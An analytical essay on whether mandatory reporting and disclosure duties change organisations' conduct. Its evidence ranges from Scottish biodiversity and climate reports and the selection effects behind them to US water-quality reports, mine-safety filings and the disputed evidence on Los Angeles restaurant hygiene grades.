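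The substantive duty requires public bodies to act in the way "best calculated" to contribute to Scotland's climate targets. The Scottish Government told the investigators that it did not use the annual reports to assess whether bodies were meeting this duty. Bodies were to decide for themselves whether they were meeting it, and anyone who disagreed could go to court. The Climate Change (Scotland) Act 2009 allowed ministers to appoint a body to monitor compliance, but fourteen years later they had not done so. The investigators found no evidence that anyone monitored, evaluated or scrutinised delivery against reported progress.

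This is compatible with the support network's annual analysis, because the network checks and totals the figures but does not tell a council whether it has done enough. The climate officers whom Environmental Standards Scotland met had never faced compliance action or received feedback on their performance. The follow-up was therefore enough to get every report filed, but it did not extend to judging performance.

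One council had tested its own compliance. Councils that did this found that it helped them see where they lacked resources, but a council that failed its own test would have had no mechanism for reporting the result to ministers.

Even so, the officers said that the climate duties helped to drive decisions and conversations with partners. Welsh biodiversity officers said much the same about section 6, which makes it more credible that the "legal hook" is a real effect. But in both countries the witnesses were mostly specialists who wanted their employers to do more, and other staff, such as finance directors, might have remembered the conversations differently.

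The investigators also judged the reported emissions data to be unreliable, which is another reason to be cautious about the ten-year trend. They were particularly concerned about Scope 3, which is thought to be the largest part of councils' emissions, and noted that only one council had provided figures for its purchasing. They recommended making Scope 3 reporting compulsory for councils. The government preferred to encourage a voluntary response, with better methods and clearer guidance.

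The later figures allow a rough check on that choice. In 2024/25, two of 32 councils (6%) reported purchasing emissions, compared with 74% of colleges and universities. Encouragement can evidently produce a good deal of reporting in one sector and almost none in another. The network attributes the gaps largely to the lack of an agreed calculation method, although universities have managed with rough estimates based on their spending.

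The government accepted the other four recommendations, including compulsory climate plans for councils and a monitoring body. Environmental Standards Scotland said it could take on the monitoring role with enough funding.

### Adaptation reports, from compulsion to invitation

The Climate Change Act 2008 gives the UK government an adaptation reporting power, which lets it ask organisations such as infrastructure operators how a changing climate will affect them and what they propose to do about it. Under this power, the government made reporting compulsory in the first round, which began in 2009, and voluntary in later rounds. Defra, the UK environment department, lists the fourth-round organisations as "invited to report" in its collection *Climate change adaptation reporting*.

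Participation apparently did not collapse, which suggests that reporting does not depend on compulsion. According to Defra's *Consultation on the Fifth Round of the Climate Adaptation Reporting Power*, the total number of organisations and sectors involved has risen with every round. The Climate Change Committee (CCC), which advises the government, reviewed the third-round reports and judged that infrastructure providers' reports were improving in quality over time.

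However, the government has also invited more organisations to report, for example by running a pilot with local authorities in the fourth round, so the total number of reports could rise even if a smaller share of those invited filed one. The department that sends the invitations also has a legal power, which may make them harder to ignore than an ordinary request.

Voluntary reporting is a particular weakness for infrastructure because systems depend on one another, so a high number of reports doesn't help much if the company that everyone else relies on hasn't reported. For example, a water company's plans for a heatwave are of limited use if nobody knows whether its electricity supply will keep working. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) notes in its summary of the committee's findings that gaps in adaptation reporting limit understanding of such risks across energy, transport and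 water.

When Defra consulted on the fourth round, mandatory reporting was the most popular option, with 33 responses (48.5%). Defra has since proposed the targeted use of mandatory reporting for the fifth round. In the same consultation, *Climate adaptation reporting*, it also sought views on extending the scheme to strategic authorities, a regional tier of English local government. The consultation has closed, and Defra is analysing the responses.

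The committee judged the quality of adaptation reports by how well organisations described their risks and preparations. Better reports therefore do not show that adaptation itself improved, since a substation can still flood even if its operator has described the risk well.

### Equality information and decisions

Britain's public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, applies more directly to decisions. Public bodies must have "due regard" to equality when they carry out their functions, and regulations in England also require many of them to publish information each year showing that they comply. Unlike the biodiversity duties, this duty has regularly led to court cases, in which people affected by a decision can argue that the body failed to consider equality properly before making it.

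A 2012 assessment by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official regulator, found that about half of English public authorities had published equality information on both their staff and the people who used their services. Publishing this information does not show whether an authority considered it before making decisions such as closing a library. An independent steering group reviewed the duty for the government in 2013 and concluded that it was too early to make a final judgement on its impact.

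## Organisations that were already motivated

The officers who credited these duties with changing their organisations may have worked for organisations that would have changed anyway. A committee of the Scottish Parliament raised this possibility in June 2018, when it asked Roseanna Cunningham, then the environment minister, whether there was any evidence that the biodiversity reporting duty added value. She agreed that bodies actively furthering biodiversity would probably do so whether or not they had to report on it.

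She also suspected that bodies which had never paid attention to the 2004 duty "do not report because they have nothing to report", and said she was looking at her officials for confirmation.

The committee largely agreed. It concluded that low reporting was closely linked to a lack of compliance with the biodiversity duty itself, perhaps because bodies did not know what they could do. Its main remedies were clearer guidance and more frequent reminders.

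These were judgements, as the committee's report contains filing rates but no figures on what filers or non-filers did for wildlife. Its evidence came from 14 written responses and two oral sessions, and organisations that volunteer evidence to a biodiversity inquiry are unlikely to ignore biodiversity.

Elsewhere in the same document, the committee was more hopeful about reporting. It wanted the government to explore making bodies report on how they had involved the public, saying this "would help to ensure that such activity takes place". If a reporting requirement can lead bodies to hold public meetings, it could presumably also lead them to do practical work such as planting hedges.

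### The argument and its premises

Put together, Cunningham's two answers suggest that the reporting duty changes little. The argument has three premises:

- Active bodies report.
- Active bodies would have acted without having to report.
- Inactive bodies do not report.

If all three claims are true, every report comes from a body whose conduct the reporting duty did not affect, and the bodies that most need to change never go through the process of writing one. This conclusion depends on two of the claims. The other, that active bodies file reports, mainly explains why the published reports look healthy.

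"Would have acted" can also mean either that an active body would have done something for wildlife anyway, which is close to what Cunningham accepted, or that it would have done exactly the same things, which is what the argument depends on. For example, a council that would have looked after its nature reserve anyway might still have ignored its cemeteries until the person writing the report rang the cemeteries department.

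### Whether active bodies report

Many motivated organisations file reports, but enough do not that filing is a poor test of motivation. Six of Scotland's 32 councils did not file a report for 2021–23. The Scottish Government's 2016 evaluation found that councils often manage their land for wildlife and run countryside ranger services, so it seems unlikely that these six did nothing in three years.

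Health bodies are harder to assess, because some of the missing reports may exist. NHS Ayrshire and Arran's *Biodiversity Duty Report 2020* describes the health board as taking a "proactive role" in conservation. According to its *Climate Emergency and Sustainability report* (2024), the board then moved its biodiversity reporting into its annual climate report to reduce the number of separate documents it sent to the government. A year later, it appended a biodiversity duty report to its *Annual Climate Emergency and Sustainability report 2023/24* (2025). It is unclear whether the board is among the three health bodies counted nationally as having reported for 2021–23, but anyone looking for a separate biodiversity report could easily have missed the board's reporting.

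If other boards made the same change, some health bodies that appear not to have reported did so elsewhere. This could help to explain why the number of health bodies known to have reported fell from at least eleven for 2018–20 to three in the next round. For 2018–20, NatureScot's *Biodiversity Duty reports*, an incomplete list of published reports, includes four regional health boards. NHS Ayrshire and Arran also reported, and six national health bodies, including the ambulance service and the State Hospital, published the joint *Biodiversity Duty Report 2018-2020* (2020). It is unlikely that all of the bodies missing from the next count, at least eight, had lost interest in wildlife.

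The joint report also suggests a more mundane explanation. A "Short Life Working Group", with a member from each of the six bodies, wrote it. When a temporary group disbands, there may be nobody left to write the next report, even if the bodies carry on as before.

Police Scotland has also reported irregularly. It describes its *Biodiversity Duty Report 2021-2023* as its second since the requirement began, although there have been four reporting rounds. A body can evidently move between the reporting and non-reporting groups, so it is risky to treat the groups as two fixed kinds of organisation.

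### Whether inactive bodies stay silent

Contrary to Cunningham's theory, some bodies file even though they seem to have little to say. NatureScot's list for 2021–23 includes the Accountant in Bankruptcy, the Student Awards Agency for Scotland and the Risk Management Authority, none of which has much obvious connection with wildlife. The Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, which looks into possible miscarriages of justice, appears in both of the last two rounds.

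The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Biodiversity Report 2021-23* (2024) covers a period that began with all staff working remotely, so for about the first year there was little opportunity for biodiversity work at the office. The Commissioner enforces freedom of information law and tells other organisations to publish information, so it has its own reasons to publish on time. Filing a report can reflect a general habit of obeying rules as well as an interest in biodiversity.

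These bodies may still have done useful things on a small scale, so their reports don't prove that inactive bodies file. The 2016 evaluation has better evidence. Its researchers reviewed 56 first-round reports and found that 12 (21%) identified no action to improve biodiversity. They gave another seven only partial credit, because measures such as cutting waste were unlikely to have much direct effect on wildlife. They also thought some bodies had acted only to meet the reporting requirement, with little tangible result.

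The 21% figure needs some caution because 14 of the 56 reports were parts of other documents, mostly sustainability reports. An author who did not know that the document would count as a biodiversity report had no reason to mention biodiversity work such as a pond. The same researchers also warned that a missing report does not necessarily mean that an organisation took no action.

### Whether active bodies would have acted anyway

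The premise that organisations were already motivated matters most and has the least evidence behind it. It is very plausible for some bodies. A national park authority does not need to report every three years to keep wildlife in mind, and Ngai and colleagues found that several bodies monitor their biodiversity work separately from the reports. For these bodies, the report may well summarise work they were already doing.

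The Association of Local Government Ecologists, by contrast, told a UK Parliament committee that English councils short of money had "little incentive" to implement their biodiversity duty to any significant degree, because they did not have to report on it and faced no reward or penalty. The duty was weaker at that time, requiring councils only to have regard to conservation. The association's members saw from the inside what councils did, but they also had a professional interest in a stronger duty. Their complaint was about the lack of rewards and penalties as well as reporting, so it does not show what reporting would achieve alone.

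In the 2016 survey, one respondent that had not reported, or did not know whether it had, said that now it knew about the requirement, it would identify what it needed to do and bring forward an internal resource plan. Here the reporting requirement came before the planning, whereas in Cunningham's account the action came first and the report followed. However, the respondent was only stating an intention, and may have meant only the work of writing the report.

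Reporting may also affect organisations already sympathetic to the duty. In *How does our work contribute to conserving biodiversity?*, Architecture and Design Scotland, the national design agency, describes its 2023 report as a way to focus on what it can do about nature loss. This is a claim about attention, and it appears on the web page announcing the report, where an organisation is unlikely to admit that the exercise wasted its time. Still, a willing organisation may not yet have worked out what to do.

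### What comparing filers with non-filers would show

Even if public bodies that file reports took three times as many conservation actions as those that don't, this wouldn't show that reporting works. The bodies that file reports may already have been more motivated to conserve.

Take 100 bodies. Forty are motivated and take 10 actions each, while 60 are indifferent and take 2 each. If 90% of the motivated bodies and 20% of the indifferent ones file, there are 36 motivated filers and 12 indifferent ones. The filers' average is

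(36 × 10 + 12 × 2) ÷ 48 = 8.0 actions.

The other 52 bodies comprise 4 motivated and 48 indifferent ones, so their average is

(4 × 10 + 48 × 2) ÷ 52 ≈ 2.6 actions.

Filers take about three times as many actions as non-filers, but the whole gap of 5.4 actions is a selection effect, and reporting caused none of it.

Now suppose that reporting does lead each motivated filer to take one extra action. The gap grows to 6.1, but the true gain is 36 actions across 100 bodies, or 0.36 per body. Treating the gap as the effect of reporting would overstate the gain by a factor of about 17.

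The same gain can also come about in other ways:

| What reporting does | Filers' average | Non-filers' average | Gap | True gain per body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.00 | 2.62 | 5.38 | 0 |
| Adds 1 action at each of the 36 motivated filers | 8.75 | 2.62 | 6.13 | 0.36 |
| Adds 3 actions at each of the 12 indifferent filers | 8.75 | 2.62 | 6.13 | 0.36 |
| Leads 36 more indifferent bodies to file and take 1 extra action each | 5.86 | 4.00 | 1.86 | 0.36 |

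The averages in the second and third rows are identical, so they can't show whether reporting pushed willing bodies a little further or improved a few indifferent ones a lot. The last row is the most awkward for an evaluator because a successful drive to get more bodies to file brings in weaker ones. The filers' average then falls and the gap shrinks, although the bodies are doing more in total, so the policy would appear to be failing if judged by the quality of the average report.

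Because motivated organisations are more likely to file, the government could use the list of missing reports to decide where to offer help or ask questions, even if reporting changed nobody's conduct directly. In the first row, 48 of the 52 non-filers (92%) are indifferent, compared with 12 of the 48 filers (25%). The real Scottish list is less reliable, since it seems to include active bodies whose reports went missing or appeared inside other documents.

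### Motivated organisations and motivated staff

The main reply to Cunningham's argument is that motivation can vary within an organisation. An organisation is motivated if its leadership gives the aim money and priority, but individual staff may be motivated even when the leadership gives it neither. For example, a council ecologist may have wanted for ten years to change how the parks department mows, without being able to make it happen. That council would not have acted without the reporting requirement.

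A reporting duty gives this person a reason to ask other departments what they have done and to show senior colleagues the answers. Ngai and colleagues found that preparing the report brought the biodiversity duty to the attention of senior staff and connected people who had not worked together before. One council interviewee said the process had "reintroduced people to the idea they had a Biodiversity Duty". An organisation whose staff had lost sight of the duty would probably not have acted on it unprompted.

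The content of the report can matter too. Interviewees wanted the reports to require figures, as climate reports do, partly because they had found it hard to justify funding requests with the existing biodiversity reports. So a narrative report may get the ecologist a meeting with the finance director but offer little to support a request for money.

In the worked example, somebody in each of the 12 indifferent bodies that file must have written the report. If that person also used it to win a few changes, the third row of the table is the right one, and the reporting duty has worked in organisations that had little motivation of their own. Reporting should then have the greatest effect where an employee is keen but the leadership is not, little effect where the leadership is already keen, and almost none where nobody cares.

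The evidence fits this account but does not establish it. Dundee City Council told the 2018 inquiry that it had no biodiversity officer, yet someone there produced a report and followed up with the government when the report went missing. That person might have pressed for changes without a reporting duty. A body with a determined ecologist is more likely both to file a report and to plant hedges, so the selection effect also applies to staff. Similarly, the Welsh officers who valued section 6 as a "hook" can't know what they would have achieved with other arguments.

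Cunningham warned that recording and reporting could detract from conservation work. This matters most in an indifferent organisation, where the ecologist who wants to change the mowing may well also have to write the report and take it through committee. The council then spends several weeks of its most motivated employee's time on a report that senior staff may never read.

### Why organisations comply

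Research on regulated businesses suggests that organisations differ in more ways than whether they are willing to comply. In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (2001), Søren Winter and Peter May studied three kinds of motive among Danish farmers under environmental rules: calculated (the costs and benefits of complying, including the risk of punishment), normative (a sense of duty) and social (a wish for others' approval). They also looked at whether farmers knew the rules and were able to follow them.

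Normative and social motives mattered as much as calculated ones, and knowledge of the rules was critical. Reporting can therefore work without fines in several ways. Someone who has to write a report must at least find out what the duty is, and may not want colleagues or neighbouring councils to see a blank page. A farmer who doesn't know a rule hasn't decided against following it, and the same is true of the public bodies that learned of the reporting duty only when the 2016 survey arrived.

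One important weakness of the comparison with Danish farmers is that they had specific rules to follow and visits from inspectors. RSPB Scotland, a bird conservation charity, told the 2018 inquiry that nobody had turned the Scottish biodiversity strategy into clear actions saying who should do what, and when. A public body could therefore know about the duty and want to comply but still not know what to do, and writing a report would reveal that problem without solving it.

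Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, in *Shades of Green* (2003), examined 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Their results at first seem to support Cunningham. The remaining differences in environmental performance between mills had less to do with which country's regulations applied than with pressure from local communities and campaigners and with managers' attitudes, with keener managers running cleaner mills.

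Over several decades the mills all became much cleaner and their performance converged, largely because regulation tightened and political pressure grew. Motivation explained much of the difference between mills, but regulation helped explain why even the laggards performed far better than mills once had. A rule that raises everyone's performance by the same amount leaves the gap between motivated and reluctant organisations unchanged, so the fact that motivated organisations do more does not show that a duty has no effect.

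The mills improved because binding limits required them to invest in equipment, not because of a duty to report. The study therefore shows a weakness in the argument, but it does not show that reporting raises standards.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would count actions or inspect land at every body, including those that never file a report, rather than rely on the bodies' own reports. It would record how motivated each body was beforehand, for example by whether it had an ecologist, a budget and a senior manager responsible. Some bodies would also have to report, or not report, for reasons unrelated to their motivation.

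England is a natural but imperfect comparison, because its councils had a biodiversity duty but no reporting requirement for years after Scottish councils had to start reporting. Researchers could compare how the two groups changed from before 2012 onwards. But the English duty was more weakly worded, other policies differed, and researchers would need comparable records of what councils were doing more than a decade ago. Old aerial photographs might show which verges councils had stopped mowing, but would provide little evidence about purchasing.

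It would be better to choose at random which bodies report first. Once ministers can specify which Scottish bodies must report, they could in principle require a random half of the eligible ones to report in one round and add the rest in the next. On average the two halves would contain equally many motivated bodies, so a difference in conduct would be due to the reporting duty. Researchers would have to compare all the bodies told to report with all those not yet told, whether or not they filed, because comparing only those that filed would reintroduce the selection effect.

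However, Scotland has only about 157 bodies in total. In the worked example, bodies differ so much that a single comparison at the end would need about 1,900 in each half to reliably detect a gain of 0.36 actions. Measuring each body before and after would help a great deal, but an effect this small might still go unnoticed if bodies' activity varies much from year to year.

A cheaper experiment would not need a change in the law. The government could telephone a random half of the bodies that missed the last round and ask where their report was. Suppose that 50% of those it called then filed, compared with 20% of the rest, and that the called group went on to take 0.3 more actions per body on average. The effect would be

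0.3 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 1 extra action for each additional body that filed.

This calculation assumes that the call changed conduct only by prompting a report, but the call might also have reminded organisations of their biodiversity duty. Researchers could check by calling another random group about the duty without mentioning the report. If those organisations improved just as much, the reminder would explain the improvement, and the government could stop requiring the report.

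## Publishing breaches of a legal standard

The Scottish and Welsh evidence comes mostly from what public bodies wrote about themselves. Breach disclosure is easier to study because researchers can count recorded violations before and after publication became compulsory. They have done this for two American requirements, one on drinking water and one on mine safety. In both, recorded violations fell in the organisations that had to publish, compared with those that did not.

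However, a violation can disappear from the records either because the organisation behaved better or because it became better at avoiding detection.

### The annual water report

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has regulated contaminants in tap water since the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974. In 1996 Congress amended the Act to require every supplier that serves a settled community to produce a yearly water-quality report. The report must list the supplier's violations during the year and explain how they could affect health. Suppliers issued the first reports, covering 1998, in July 1999.

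The law requires larger suppliers to do more to put the report in front of people:

| People served | What the supplier had to do |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide the report on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it locally, for example in a newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online |

These thresholds are useful because they largely remove the selection effect. A supplier with 10,100 customers has to mail its report and one with 9,900 does not, regardless of how much either cares about clean water.

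Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, used the mailing threshold to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that the larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, which reviews disclosure laws, says the study found that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

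The main rival explanation is that large suppliers would have improved faster after 1998 even without any report, because they have more staff and can spread the cost of treatment over more households. When the EPA tightened its arsenic limit, for example, compliance cost about $407 per household for the smallest suppliers and $1 for the largest. Bennear and Olmstead therefore let the change after 1998 vary smoothly with size and counted only a jump at the threshold as an effect of mailing.

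### The national follow-up

The Massachusetts study covered 517 suppliers in one state, so it could not show much about the different forms of disclosure. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), Baker, Bennear and Olmstead extended the analysis to 46,900 suppliers across the country, from 1990 to 2001. Two of the three had written the Massachusetts study, so this was not an independent check.

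They counted only health-based violations, in which a contaminant exceeded its limit or the supplier did not treat the water as required. They matched each supplier that had to publish its report with a very small one that only had to provide it on request. Both suppliers in a pair were in the same region, had the same type of owner and water source, and had a similar number of violations before 1998. Without matching, the groups would have been very different, since public authorities owned 80% of the larger suppliers but only 26% of the very small ones.

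The average number of violations per supplier per year changed as follows:

| Group | Before 1998 | From 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to publish | 0.127 | 0.103 | −0.024 |
| On request only | 0.117 | 0.132 | +0.015 |

The difference between the two changes is

−0.024 − 0.015 = −0.039,

or 39 fewer violations a year for every 1,000 suppliers. The estimate is the same after adjusting for size and for conditions in each state and year. It amounts to about a third of the average for suppliers that had to publish, and it stayed roughly constant over the four years that followed.

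Nearly two-fifths of this effect comes from the very small suppliers getting worse. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the larger ones would also have got worse without the rule. Baker and colleagues tested this by pretending the rule had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997. They found no effect in any of those years, so the two groups had been following similar trends before the rule.

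In another check, they left out suppliers with 10,000 or more customers and allowed for a curved relationship between size and violations, and they could no longer find an effect. They suggest that the larger suppliers may account for much of the result. That is plausible, but the suppliers with 501 to 9,999 customers are the most similar to the control group, so the comparison should be most convincing for them.

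The national results also give little support to the original finding about mailing. Baker and colleagues compared suppliers that had to mail their reports with similar ones that only had to publish them, and found a difference of 0.004 violations a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. At the most favourable end of the margin of error, mailing would reduce violations by about 22%, well below the 30% to 44% reduction in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts study had too few suppliers to separate the effects of the different forms of disclosure, so its figure may include some of the effect of having to publish reports.

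The same method estimates a large reduction from online posting, of 0.059 violations a year. But this estimate comes from only 415 very large suppliers, and the effect disappears in a model that includes all three requirements. In that model, mailing has a small additional effect instead. Baker and colleagues reasonably conclude that disclosure itself seems to matter more than its format. Since 2013 the EPA has let suppliers post the report online instead of mailing it, if they mail customers a notice saying where to find it. These results don't suggest that the change did much harm.

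### Why suppliers responded

Customers have little power over a water supplier, which is almost always a local monopoly. A household that switches to bottled water still needs tap water for showers and laundry. Baker and colleagues estimate that drinking accounts for about 3% of household water use, so switching would hardly reduce the supplier's sales.

Political pressure is more believable, because half the suppliers are publicly owned and residents can complain to officials. If it were the explanation, suppliers might respond more strongly where customers were richer, better educated or more inclined to vote for environmental protection, but the researchers found no consistent pattern. The test is rough because it uses county averages, and a supplier may serve a town that is not typical of its county.

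The remaining explanations involve changes inside the supplier. Baker and colleagues think the most likely is that operators learned from measuring and reporting their performance and improved their processes, which would also explain why the effect lasted. They could not test this because they had no data on those processes.

Their explanation does not fit the timing well. Violations were already lower in 1998, but suppliers did not issue their first reports until July 1999, so the drop can hardly be due to suppliers learning from the reports or customers complaining about them. Suppliers also learned nothing new about their own violations from the law, because they had been reporting them to the EPA for years. It seems more likely that managers took more care in 1998 because they knew it would be the first year covered by the public reports.

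The control group also suggests that publication itself had an effect. Baker and colleagues say that every community supplier, including the smallest, has to generate a report, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the small suppliers as exempt. If the small suppliers did write reports, both groups compiled them but differed in whether the reports went out to readers who had not asked for them. The one-third reduction would then be an effect of publication, on top of any effect of writing the report.

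This may help explain why the reports prompted a response despite their poor quality. The Transparency Policy Project judged that they had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, despite expert advice. A manager who dislikes seeing a violation in the local newspaper has a reason to prevent one even if the rest of the report is badly written.

### Whether the water became cleaner

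Water suppliers have some control over whether a violation goes on record, because they take the samples themselves. Suppose a rule allows bacteria in no more than 5% of a month's samples, and a supplier finds them in 3 out of 50, or 6%. If it takes another 12 samples and all are clean, the result becomes 3 out of 62, or 4.8%, and the supplier avoids a violation without improving the water.

*Sampling out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) examined monthly data from more than 500 Massachusetts suppliers between 1993 and 2003. The suppliers that could most easily avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely to take them. If suppliers had taken only the number of samples the law required, a significant number of additional violations would have occurred.

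This evidence comes from the same state and largely the same years as the original disclosure study, and compulsory publication gives suppliers another reason to take the extra samples. If the practice became more common after 1998, some of the reported improvement was not real. The problem could be just as large nationally, because about 84% of the health-based violations in the national data concern microbes. Baker and colleagues could not check this because the sampling records are kept on paper in regional offices, and collecting them for Massachusetts alone had taken a year.

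Suppliers could also delay a test when they expected a bad result, committing a procedural violation for failing to test instead of a more alarming one for contamination. The original research plan, as summarised by the grants database Grantome, included a check for this behaviour. The check would be hard to carry out on the national data, because federal auditors found that states correctly reported only about 16% of monitoring and reporting violations to the EPA, compared with 76% of health-based violations.

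Baker and colleagues tested for one undesirable response. More chlorine kills more microbes, but it also produces more by-products that may cause cancer over many years. A supplier worried about its report might accept more by-products to avoid a violation for bacteria, which customers tend to mind more. They found no increase in by-product violations, but the dataset contained only 642 of these, against more than 53,000 for microbes, so a modest increase would have been hard to detect. Until 2002, suppliers could also switch to disinfectants whose by-products had no legal limit.

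The law very probably reduced recorded violations, but it is unclear how much of the reduction came from cleaner water, because extra care and extra sampling would both have started in 1998 and could both have lasted.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Mine safety is a better test of whether conduct changed, because government inspectors record the violations. It also makes the effect of publicity easier to isolate. A section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which is mainly a financial law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. According to *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, the SEC's rules require companies to disclose specified violations, orders and citations, the related penalties and legal actions, and deaths.

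Almost all of this information was already public, because mine operators reported it to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which put it on its website. The new law mostly required the same information to appear in a document that investors were more likely to read. Any effect would therefore come from making known facts more prominent, since neither the safety standard nor the measurements had changed.

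In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines. The same safety law and inspectors covered both. According to Woody's summary of the results for 151 registered owners, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, injuries fell by 13%, and productivity declined.

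These three results are more persuasive together than any one would be alone. Counting citations per inspection hour keeps a mine from looking safer simply because inspectors spent less time there. Inspectors might still become more reluctant to write citations that shareholders will see, or companies might argue harder against them, but neither would lead to fewer injuries.

Injury figures are imperfect because they depend on what operators report. However, the financial reports cover deaths but not injuries in general, so a company would have gained little with investors by hiding an injury such as a broken wrist. Productivity also fell, as one would expect if mines were working more carefully, for example by stopping a machine to repair a guard. A company that only improved its paperwork would have no reason to produce less coal per worker. This evidence suggests that conduct changed more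 in the mines than anyone can show for water.

The comparison is limited because companies choose whether to sell shares to the public. The water study largely avoids this problem, since a water supplier falls on one side of a threshold more or less by accident. If something else put more pressure on the well-known listed companies after 2010, such as a union campaign or a nervous insurer, its effect would appear in the results as an effect of disclosure.

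Investors' reactions help connect the change to the disclosures themselves. Companies have to file a separate notice when they receive an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before the mine can correct it. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier draft of the study, reports that companies' value fell by an average of 0.39% when they disclosed such an order. For a company worth $2 billion, that is about $8 million. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an account from Chicago Booth, the business school where some of the researchers worked, adds that mutual funds reduced their holdings in companies that disclosed these orders.

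The share price moved after the notice, so many investors evidently had not been checking the regulator's website, where the same information was already available. This doesn't fully answer Cohen's question about whether investors respond to bad publicity or only to the fines they expect to follow, because an investor who learns of a dangerous mine from a financial filing may sell for either reason. But the order and any fine would have come without the filing too, so the extra pressure on managers came from investors noticing the order.

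The mine study therefore supports the claim that republishing information can change conduct even when it was already public. It probably does so only when the information reaches people who have some power over the organisation and were not looking at the old source. A second copy on another government website might have had no effect.

The effect is smaller than the one-third reduction in water violations, but the two figures are not comparable. The mining figure measures the added effect of republishing existing records more prominently, whereas most water customers had probably never seen their supplier's record before.

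### The dispute over restaurant grades

For many years, the best-known example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade in restaurant windows. Los Angeles County introduced grading on 16 January 1998. Restaurants already had to meet hygiene rules and undergo inspections. Now they could display an A, B or C based on the result, and many cities in the county made the display compulsory. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had begun to consider hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness had fallen by 20%.

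The last finding was very influential, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world introduced restaurant grades after it appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials and commentators had cited it in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. The three researchers had believed the finding themselves, but while planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle, they discovered that hospital admissions for food-related illness varied so much from year to year that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect.

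Jin and Leslie had used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained hospital records back to 1983 and reports of salmonella illness back to 1964. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the original study began. Contamination at a single large egg ranch seems to have been the main cause, and producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Illness then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants:

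| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year Los Angeles began grading restaurants, the rate fell by 20% there and by 41% in Orange County. The original control group was the rest of California, but the outbreak caused by bad eggs had not reached much of that area, so the recovery from the outbreak looked like an effect of grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grading in 1998, they found an equally large "effect".

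The model also had a technical flaw. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second control, on the reasoning that restaurant hygiene should not affect them. But their model assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, while allowing the two trends to differ inside it. The changes after grading, on a logarithmic scale where −0.20 is a fall of about 18%, were in fact:

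| Hospital admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Food-related | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 |

Comparing like with like gives

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

which is practically no effect. The original model instead replaced both figures in the right-hand column with their average, −0.05. It therefore gives

(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27,

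an apparent fall of 24% that grading did not cause. With the whole of California as the control group, correcting the flaw reduces the estimated effect by about a third for compulsory grades and a little under a half for voluntary ones. Allowing for the outbreak removes the rest.

In their reply, which has the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accepted that there was no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for instance because restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. If so, comparing Los Angeles with those counties would hide a real effect.

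Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such a spillover should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually. The county had more than 20,000 restaurants, each due one or two inspections a year, so it could not have graded them all at once. Yet the supposed effect appeared at full size across ten counties in the first quarter of 1998. They also extended the data back two years, to 1993, and found that Los Angeles had not followed the same trend as the rest of the state before grading. They report that Jin and Leslie agreed that the corrected model's results were more trustworthy.

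Ho and his co-authors make the stronger case, but they did not show that grades have no effect on illness. The margin of error around their corrected estimate for compulsory grading runs from a fall in illness of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. That makes the well-known figure of a 20% fall unlikely. A 10% fall would still fit the data, and would have prevented many cases of food poisoning.

They also did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers. Higher scores are open to the same doubt as fewer water violations, because an inspector decides the score and knows that a point or two may lose the restaurant its A. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions, with a focus on San Diego and New York. It found that New York inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable. A rise in scores is therefore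 weak evidence of cleaner kitchens unless something measured outside the inspection, such as illness rates, also improves.

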